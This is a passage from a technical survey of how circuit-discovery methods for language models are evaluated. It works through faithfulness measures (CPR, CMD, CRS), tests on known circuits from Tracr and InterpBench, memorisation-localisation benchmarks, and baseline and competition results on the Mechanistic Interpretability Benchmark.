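An invented example shows how the summaries can disagree. Curve A starts at 0.5 for the smallest circuit and settles at 1. Curve B stays at 0 up to 1% of the edges, then rises to twice the full model's level. In the table, the linear weight is each circuit size's total coefficient in the trapezoidal sum for CPR and CMD, and the logarithmic weight is each size's share of CRS.

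| Size | Linear weight | Logarithmic weight | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.106 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.106 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.091 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.106 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.106 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.106 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |

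For CPR, multiply each value by its linear weight. The first four sizes add only 0.011 to A's total and the other six add 0.985, so A has a CPR of 0.996. For B, the sum is

0.02 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.075 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.60

For CMD, use the distance from 1 instead. A differs from 1 only at the four smallest sizes:

0.0005 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.4 + 0.004 × 0.2 + 0.0075 × 0.1 = 0.003

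B is a full unit below 1 at those sizes, which adds 0.014. The rest of its CMD is

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.66

The total is 0.68, hardly better than a random ranking, and nearly all of it is overshoot.

CRS caps every value at 1 and uses the logarithmic weights. A's four smallest circuits contribute 0.28 and the rest contribute 0.61, for a total of 0.88. B's four smallest circuits contribute 0, the next two contribute 0.02 and 0.08, and the last four contribute 0.39, for a total of 0.50. The contributions are rounded, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.

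| Measure | Curve A | Curve B | Better curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.68 | A |
| CRS (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.50 | A |

CPR measures how strongly the circuits favour the right answer, mostly at large sizes. It suits a researcher who wants to collect the components that promote an answer and does not mind losing those that oppose it. CMD measures how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's preference, which matters for explaining the model's uncertainty and errors as well as its successes. Like CPR, CMD gives more weight to large circuits, so if A's four smallest circuits did nothing, its CMD would rise only from 0.003 to 0.014.

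CRS measures how much of the behaviour small circuits can recover. Someone with time to examine only 1% of the edges would choose A over B, because A's circuit of that size has a faithfulness of 0.9 and B's has a faithfulness of 0.

CRS adds a cap to CPR and replaces its linear weights with logarithmic ones. Either change alone would put A ahead. With only the cap, A scores 0.996 and the other curve 0.96, which is close to a tie. With only the logarithmic weights, they score 0.88 and 0.76. Most of A's lead in CRS therefore comes from combining the two changes. Curves from real methods can swap rank in the same way, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues show for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B.

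## Testing methods on networks whose circuit is known

CPR, CMD and CRS score a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it preserves. Researchers can also test an attribution method on a behaviour whose circuit they already know and count how many of the right components it finds. They may know the circuit because someone analysed the network by hand, because researchers built the network to follow a given algorithm, or because they chose which weights to store a text in.

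### Recovering circuits found by hand

Conmy et al. tested their method on circuits that other researchers had found by hand, and Syed et al. and Bian et al. later did the same. These tests treat the search as a classification problem, in which the components of the hand-found circuit are positives and all others are negatives. The true positive rate is the share of positives the method selects, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives it selects. If a method selects 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and 20 of them belong to the 26-head IOI circuit, its true positive rate is 20/26, or 77%, and its false positive rate is 10/118, or 8%.

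The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the method selects more components. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen component of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen component outside it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random rankings average 0.5. Suppose a ranking of five edges puts the circuit's two edges in first and third place. There are six ways to pair an edge in the circuit with an edge outside it, and the circuit's edge ranks higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

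A method can have a high AUROC even when the top of its ranking is wrong. For example, if a circuit has 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a method whose top 1,000 edges are all outside the circuit still has an AUROC of 0.97 if it ranks the circuit's 100 edges next.

On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the smaller graph left after EAP had removed the low-scoring edges. This recovered the circuit found by hand better than EAP alone, so they recommend running EAP first, then ACDC.

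Bian and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, and measured both rates after selecting 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the nodes. They conjecture that IBCircuit did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than because the task has many acceptable answers, which makes it harder to learn from. Errors in the hand-found circuit could also have contributed.

Agreement with a hand-found circuit is weak evidence that a method is accurate, for several reasons. Wang and colleagues found the IOI heads largely by patching, so a method that approximates patching may match their circuit because it misses the same components. Their circuit also leaves out MLP blocks, so correctly selecting one would count as a false positive unless the experimenter excludes them from the comparison, as Hanna and colleagues did. Syed and colleagues add that such tests are only possible for tasks that people already understand.

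### Why overlap does not guarantee faithfulness

A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

A single missing connection can cause such a failure. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit needs, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Yet at around 250 edges, the EAP circuit began to share more nodes and edges with the circuit from exact patching than the far more faithful EAP-IG circuit did. Overlap counts every edge equally. If a crucial edge in a 250-edge circuit is swapped for a useless one, the Jaccard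 index between the original and altered circuits is still 249/251, or 0.99.

The 0% for IOI may be partly due to the hand-found circuit containing only heads. The faithfulness test also replaces the activations of MLP blocks outside the circuit, so a circuit could include all the right heads and still fail because it lacks an MLP block. The hand-found Greater-Than circuit includes MLP blocks, which might explain why matching 90% of its nodes gave a better result.

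Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks, testing each circuit on the other tasks as well as its own. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between node overlap and faithfulness was 0.86. As expected, circuits with almost no overlap failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeeded, but intermediate overlap was much less informative. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" … "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of" … "Albania") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Node overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

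They also tried recall, the share of one circuit's components that the other includes. Recall depends on the direction of the comparison and reflected the wide coverage of the large category circuit, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

Low overlap doesn't prove that a method failed either, as the interchangeable circuits in Pythia showed. Hanna and colleagues accept that overlap might still be useful for measuring completeness, meaning whether a circuit includes every important component, even those that work against the right answer. But the hand-found circuit would itself have to be complete.

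### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can avoid relying on a human analysis by building a network with a circuit of their choice. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can compute.

One Tracr example, frac_prevs, computes at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, x, x, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Tracr sets the weights directly, without training, so the experimenter knows which block marks the tokens and which head averages the marks.

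The resulting networks are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. They also lack superposition, the storage of many features in the same dimensions, which researchers think is common in trained networks. These differences can make a method look better than it is. A rule that selects every component with non-zero weights could find the circuit in a Tracr model, but in an ordinary model it would select everything. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream to make their models more realistic, but components that were entirely zero remained so.

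### Training a transformer to follow a given circuit

InterpBench uses Tracr's circuits but trains new transformers to implement them. The new models have up to four heads per layer, whereas Tracr models usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues assign each head of the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP block to the MLP block in the same layer. The new model's unassigned heads should not influence the answer.

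To make the assigned components do the right work, they start from interchange intervention training (IIT), an existing method that makes the same activation swap in both models:

1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the Tracr model on the base, but give one component the activation it has on the source. Record the output.
3. Make the same swap in the assigned component of the new model, and train the new model to produce that output.

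For frac_prevs, suppose the base input is x, a, x, x and the source input is a, a, x, a, whose marks are 0, 0, 1, 0. When the Tracr model runs on the base with the source's marks swapped in, it outputs 0.25 at the last position. The new model must learn to output 0.25 after the same swap, even though three of the four tokens in its input are "x". It can do this only if the assigned block carries the marks.

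IIT never intervenes on unassigned components, so they may still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes. IIT could produce a network in which this node outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. The other two cancel, so the network gives 5 for x = 1. Replacing the first node's value with its value for x = 4 changes the output to 14, as it should, so IIT finds no error. But doing the same to the second node changes the output to 8, although that node should have no effect.

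Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss that penalises the model when swapping the activation of an unassigned component makes its output incorrect for the base input. Another loss trains the model to answer correctly without any swap. Gupta and colleagues continue training until swaps of both assigned and unassigned components give the required output on 100% of held-out cases.

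InterpBench has 86 models. The circuits in 85 of them come from RASP programs, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

In models trained with IIT alone, some components outside the circuit strongly affected the output. With SIIT's added loss, such components had little effect under counterfactual or mean ablation, but some still mattered under zero ablation. This is possible because SIIT lets an unassigned component add a value to the computation, as long as that value is the same for every input in the task. Counterfactual ablation leaves this constant in place, but zero ablation removes it. The known circuit is therefore the right answer for methods that identify which components carry information about the input, but not for methods that use zero ablation.

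The formula for the added loss also swaps only one unassigned component at a time, so it would not detect two such components that affect the output only when both change.

### How realistic the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT models with Tracr models and with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. On the frac_prevs task, the weights of an MLP block in the SIIT model were distributed much like those in the normally trained model, while most of the Tracr model's weights were zero. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks at a range of thresholds, ablated the nodes it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. As the threshold changed, the accuracy of the SIIT models followed that of the normally trained models more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr models did.

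These results show that SIIT models are more realistic than Tracr models, but only for small networks that each do one simple task. A large language model uses the same components for many tasks, which the InterpBench models do not have to do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results may therefore differ in larger models. They still regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on the most capable language models.

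That argument assumes that a method's difficulties here would also occur in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores on the intervention tests. Such small gradients would disadvantage gradient-based methods for a reason that need not apply to ordinary language models.

### Results on InterpBench

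Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models by their AUROC over edges. ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns masks for nodes and one for edges. For the comparison with the node version, the p-value was about 0.0004, and a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen node-version score 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found little difference between ACDC and the node version on a small number of tasks, mainly using circuits found by hand.

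EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but this does not follow, because with only 16 models a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. The ranking also varied between models, and on one of them every method except EAP did better than ACDC.

Mueller and colleagues trained their own model of this kind for MIB, with six layers of four heads. It implements the simplified IOI circuit, whose three steps correspond to the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. They report these AUROC scores over edges:

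| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activation form | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, input form | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, with integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 |
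| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, which suggests that chance can shift a result on this model by several hundredths. The order of the methods between 0.71 and 0.78 is therefore uncertain, and it comes from a single network with a single circuit. EAP with mean ablation does relatively well here but scores well below EAP-IG on ordinary models.

Exact patching's lower-than-random score is surprising, since EAP only estimates the effects that exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching takes so long, and note that the effect of one edge may not predict the effect of ablating several. But noise from a small sample should bring the score closer to 0.5, not far below it. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, almost the same as EAP with counterfactual ablation,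 so the scores probably contain information about the circuit. Perhaps many of the circuit's edges had negative scores and the ranking placed them at the bottom.

A method's score may also depend on how the known circuit is defined. In Gupta and colleagues' IOI model, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a whole layer, so training does not determine how the computation is split among that layer's heads. If Mueller and colleagues also labelled edges by whole layer, the circuit could include heads that do nothing. A method would then be penalised for correctly giving those heads' edges a score of zero.

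### Finding planted and memorised text

Language models also reproduce passages that they memorised in training. Researchers can create a test with a known answer by training a model to memorise a new text while updating only a small set of weights. They then check whether an attribution method finds those weights. For example, if they updated the weights of 100 out of 10,000 neurons and the method's top 100 includes 60 of those neurons, it has found 60% of them. A random choice of 100 neurons would find 1% on average.

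*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) introduces two benchmarks and compares gradient methods with methods from network pruning, such as hard concrete masks. The INJ benchmark uses planted text, and the DEL benchmark uses text that models had already memorised. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes INJ as a test against a known location and DEL as a test of practical use. DEL measures whether removing the neurons that a method selects makes the model forget a memorised text. The methods could find neurons that contributed to memorisation, but removing those neurons often affected the model's memory of other texts too.

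The known answer in a planting test is where the researchers changed the weights, but the model may also need other components to reproduce the text, such as those that recognise the prompt and turn the stored information into words. A method that ranks those components highly counts as wrong, even if the model cannot produce the text without them.

Planted text may also be easier to locate than text that a model memorises in ordinary training. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that memorising a paragraph word for word depends on many trigger tokens and on the model's general language ability, and that the paragraph is not stored at any single point. Other studies cited there differ on which layers matter. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorised passages produce larger gradients in the lower layers, which also contain a head closely associated with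 memorisation. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced memorisation while preserving the model's performance by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. These results may be compatible, since lower layers could recognise a passage and higher layers could help to output it, but they make it hard to define one correct location for a memorised text.

DEL avoids this difficulty because it does not need a known location. However, removing neurons may delete a text by damaging something that many texts depend on, just as ablating a circuit can harm several tasks. The experimenter therefore also needs to check texts that the model should still remember. Models made for studying memorisation, such as the *Hubble* (2025) suite, could help the experimenter choose these controls, but an experimenter who knows which texts a model has memorised still does not know where it stores them.

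## Comparing methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Networks with a known circuit are small and artificial, and nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Researchers can still compare methods on ordinary models if they all use the same tasks, prompts and measurements. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, sets all three. In its circuit-localisation track, researchers supply only the circuits, or a score for each component, which is used to build the circuits.

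### Tasks and models

The track has four tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) is the familiar task with Mary and John. The arithmetic task consists of additions and subtractions with numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". In the multiple-choice task (MCQA), the prompt contains the answer. For example, a statement that a box is brown is followed by a question about the box's colour and four colours labelled A to D, so the model only has to find the right letter. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses the same multiple-choice format for school science questions, with an easy set and a challenge set, but these questions also require some knowledge of science.

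Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had studied them less. A method developed on IOI therefore also has to work on less familiar tasks.

The four ordinary models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. (The fifth model is the small network with a known circuit from the previous section.) The track does not score every model on every task:

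| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic | no | no | no | yes |
| MCQA | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ARC, easy | no | no | yes | yes |
| ARC, challenge | no | no | no | yes |

The benchmark focuses on pairs of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. A model that mostly guesses has no consistent behaviour for a circuit to explain, and its faithfulness scores would be unstable. If a model's average logit difference is 0.1 on the original prompts and −0.1 on the counterfactual ones, the denominator of faithfulness is 0.2, so a change of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference changes its faithfulness by 0.5. With averages of 3.5 and −3.4, the same change in logit difference changes faithfulness by about 0.01.

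Accuracy may not explain every missing pair, since the benchmark's second track tests Gemma 2 on addition. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for five of the 11 pairs and GPT-2 small for one, so an average over all pairs gives Llama more weight than any other model.

### Prompts, counterfactuals and splits

Each prompt has one fixed counterfactual partner, so every method answers the same question.

Arad and colleagues give the number of prompts in each split:

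| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Researchers find circuits on the training prompts and tune their settings on the validation prompts. They can check their progress on the public test set as often as they like, so they could accidentally tune a method to it. The private test set guards against this because researchers can evaluate on it only through the leaderboard. For IOI, the private prompts also use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets, so a circuit that depends on particular names should do worse on them.

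The MCQA sets are very small. With 50 prompts, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 prompts. CMD and CPR are not accuracies, but on MCQA they are computed from the same 50 prompts, so a small lead could easily be due to chance.

### How a submission works

A researcher who wants a score on the private test set takes these steps:

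1. For each pair of model and task, prepare either one file with a score for every component, or nine files that each list the components in a circuit of a given size. The sizes run from 0.1% to 50% of the network.
2. Upload the files to a repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, with one folder for each pair.
3. Enter the repository's address and a name for the method on the leaderboard's submission page.
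4. Wait for the leaderboard to run the circuits on the private prompts. It gives everything outside each circuit its counterfactual value, measures faithfulness at each size and calculates CPR and CMD.

The nine circuits in GPT-2 small contain between 32 and about 16,000 edges. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million edges in total, counted the same way, so its smallest circuit has about 1,600.

If researchers upload scores, the leaderboard selects the highest-scoring components at each circuit size. If they upload finished circuits, they can select components with any rule, such as integer linear programming, so an entry can rank higher because of better selection even if its scores are no better than those of the methods below it.

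### Baseline results on CMD

CMD measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, so lower scores are better. The table shows the scores that Arad and colleagues list for the main baselines. "EAP, means" estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its mean, while the methods in the three columns to its right use counterfactual values. The last row is a simple average over the 11 pairs.

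| Task and model | Random | EAP, means | EAP | EAP-IG, input form | EAP-IG, activation form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
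| MCQA, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

All these methods do far better than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve on plain attribution patching, but the CMD scores for edges only weakly support this. The input form of EAP-IG has a lower CMD than plain EAP on four pairs, a higher CMD on three and the same CMD on four. Its only large advantage is on IOI in Qwen2.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain EAP has the best average CMD of the three, at 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the input form and 0.16 for the activation form.

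The activation form scores well on most of the table but poorly on ARC in Llama-3.1-8B. It is also the slowest of the three. With five steps, it takes 320 passes in Llama, compared with five for the input form.

Several rows leave little room for improvement. On IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods score 0.01 or less. A method whose four smallest circuits did nothing could also score 0.01, so these scores do not show that the circuits are good at every size.

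*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the track to test a new version of the backward pass, replacing the gradient in plain EAP and in the input form of EAP-IG with the modified gradient of relevance patching. It reports CMD on the five Llama tasks. It describes the two original methods as the benchmark's best attribution methods, which agrees with the averages above. It also notes that plain EAP, which takes its gradient on the original prompt, differs from the input form of EAP-IG run with a single step. The two are identical in the formula by Hanna and colleagues, so the experiments' code probably places the points on the path differently.

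### Baseline results on CPR

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher scores are better, and overshooting the full model's performance raises the score. Arad and colleagues list more methods for CPR than for CMD, including exact patching of edges and two methods that score nodes.

| Task and model | Exact patching | EAP, means | EAP | EAP-IG, input | EAP-IG, activation | Nodes, AP | Nodes, AP with IG |
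|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 | – | 0.68 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | – | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | – | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
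| MCQA, Gemma 2 | – | 0.33 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | – | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| ARC easy, Gemma 2 | – | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | – | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Average | – | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

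The evidence for integrated gradients is much stronger here. The input form of EAP-IG beats plain EAP on all 11 pairs, often by a wide margin. It also beats the activation form on nine pairs and ties with it on one.

The IOI results for Qwen2.5 suggest why CPR and CMD disagree about plain EAP. EAP's CPR there is 0.26, about what a useless ranking would get, but its CMD is 0.15. A single set of circuits with a CMD of 0.15 would have a CPR of at least 0.85, so the two scores must come from different circuits. If the CPR circuits contain the edges with the highest signed scores and the CMD circuits those with the highest absolute scores, then EAP found many of the influential edges but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated gradients would then help mainly by correcting the signs, which matter much more for CPR than for CMD.

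CPR scores also vary between tasks for reasons unrelated to the method. The input form scores 3.20 on IOI in Gemma 2 but 0.99 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, even though its CMD on arithmetic is 0.00, the best possible score. Gemma 2 probably has strong components that oppose the right answer on IOI, as GPT-2 small does, and leaving them out produces overshoot. Llama appears to have few such components for arithmetic. Averaging CPR over tasks therefore gives the most weight to the tasks where overshoot is easiest.

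Arad and colleagues leave uniform gradient sampling and information flow routes out of their tables. Mueller and colleagues report that uniform gradient sampling performs well, and they name attribution patching and mask learning as the best approaches. They do not list information flow routes among the strong methods in their summary, which is unsurprising because that method scores edges without reference to the answer under study.

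### Edges against nodes

Mueller and colleagues found that circuits of edges do better than circuits of nodes. On CMD the gap is large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives these scores for the node method with integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Nodes, AP with IG | EAP-IG, input form |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | 0.33 | 0.14 |
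| ARC, easy | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.67 | 0.22 |

On the two ARC sets, the node circuits are hardly better than random.

Node methods probably score poorly in GPT-2 small because a node counts as all its outgoing edges, so even a single first-layer head is too large for the four smallest circuits. This problem nearly disappears in larger models. A first-layer head in Llama-3.1-8B has 3,009 outgoing edges, or 0.19% of the total, so it fits into every circuit except the smallest. The poor node scores in Llama must have another cause. If only 50 of those 3,009 edges matter for the task, an edge method can include the 50 and use the rest of its budget elsewhere, while a node method has to include them all. The unwanted edges may also carry information that works against the answer.

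Edge methods do not beat node methods on every task when scored by CPR. The node method with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any baseline on MCQA in both Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama it scores 1.87, well above the 1.05 of the best edge method. A score that high is only possible with a lot of overshoot, so these circuits promote the right letter much more strongly than the full model does. The node ranking might still be useful to someone looking for components that help Llama choose the right letter.

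### Counterfactual values against means

Scores based on counterfactual values also do better than scores based on means. Plain EAP has a lower CMD with counterfactual values than with means on all 11 pairs, and a higher CPR on nine. Optimal ablation, which trains the replacement values, has results for only three pairs. Its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.30, compared with 0.03 for counterfactual values, and it is slightly worse than counterfactual values on the other two pairs.

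This result depends partly on how the benchmark tests circuits. The leaderboard replaces everything outside a circuit with counterfactual values, even if the method used a different replacement to find the circuit. Suppose an edge carries the value 6 on the original prompt, 5.9 on the counterfactual prompt and 2 on average, and the gradient is 0.5. Replacing the value with its mean gives an estimated effect of (2 − 6) × 0.5 = −2, so the edge ranks high. But the test changes the value only from 6 to 5.9, which has an estimated effect of −0.05. A ranking based on means therefore fills small circuits with edges that hardly matter in the test.

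Results on the network with a known circuit support this explanation. The score for that network counts correct edges and involves no ablation, and EAP with means did slightly better on it than EAP with counterfactual values. The safest conclusion is that researchers should score components with the same kind of ablation that the test will use. The results do not show that counterfactual values would still do better if the test used means.

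### Why exact patching does not always win

EAP and EAP-IG can match or beat exact patching, even though exact patching measures what EAP only estimates. Exact patching has the highest CPR of the baselines on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.30. On IOI in Qwen2.5, however, it scores 1.21, while both forms of EAP-IG score 1.63. On MCQA in the same model, it scores 0.85, the same as plain EAP.

Mueller and colleagues suggested two reasons for exact patching's poor result on the known circuit, and both could apply here too. One is that the method takes so long that they may have used too few prompts. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 180,000 edges, more than five times as many as GPT-2 small, and each edge needs its own run. Even if runs took equally long in both models, the same computing time would cover less than a fifth as many prompts. The problem is much worse for larger models, and the table has no exact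 patching scores for Gemma 2 or Llama.

The other reason would apply even with unlimited computation. Exact patching ranks edges by the effect of changing each one while the rest of the network stays intact, but the benchmark measures the effect of ablating thousands of edges together. Exact patching can therefore miss redundant edges that the input form of EAP-IG detects, as in the OR gate example. Comparing exact patching on 100 and 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5 would help show which reason matters more.

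### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark, inviting researchers to submit new methods to either of two tracks (*Shared Task*, 2025). Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track. Arad and colleagues conclude that ensembling gave the best CPR and that stable edge selection gave especially strong CMD.

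Both approaches have scores on only three pairs:

| Task and model | CPR, best baseline | CPR, ensemble | CPR, edge selection | CMD, best baseline | CMD, ensemble | CMD, edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

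The ensemble in the table is the best entry by Mondorf and colleagues, which averages three gradient methods with warm-started masks. It had the highest CPR on all three pairs, though on IOI in Qwen2.5 it tied with an average of the gradient methods alone. That average scored only 0.79 on MCQA, while the input form of EAP-IG, one of the methods it includes, scored 1.16, so averaging can do worse than a single good method. The ensemble's gain on MCQA came from adding the masks, which scored 1.16 by themselves.

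The evidence that edge selection improves CMD is weaker than the summary suggests. Nikankin and colleagues submitted scores for nine model-task pairs. Their method had the best CMD outright on one, ARC easy in Gemma 2, where it scored 0.03 and the three counterfactual baselines scored 0.04. It tied for best on three IOI pairs. On MCQA in Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The small training set cannot fully explain this, since the method did reasonably well on MCQA in the other two models. Without the Llama MCQA pair, its average CMD is 0.03, and the average for the input form of EAP-IG is almost identical.

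Edge selection looks better on CPR, where it outperforms the input form of EAP-IG on seven of the nine pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it raises the IOI score from 2.08 to 2.39 and the MCQA score from 1.05 to 1.22. The method may therefore be most useful for CPR, although it did not win the competition on that measure.

The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. On IOI in Qwen2.5 it had a CPR of 0.35 and a CMD of 0.57, which is closer to a random ranking than to plain EAP. Arad and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. The method's remaining scores are a CPR of 0.45 and a CMD of 0.54. One table lists its score under MCQA in Qwen2.5, and the other under arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. The two scores add up to almost 1, as they would if they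 came from a single set of circuits without overshoot, so one of the two positions is probably a misprint.

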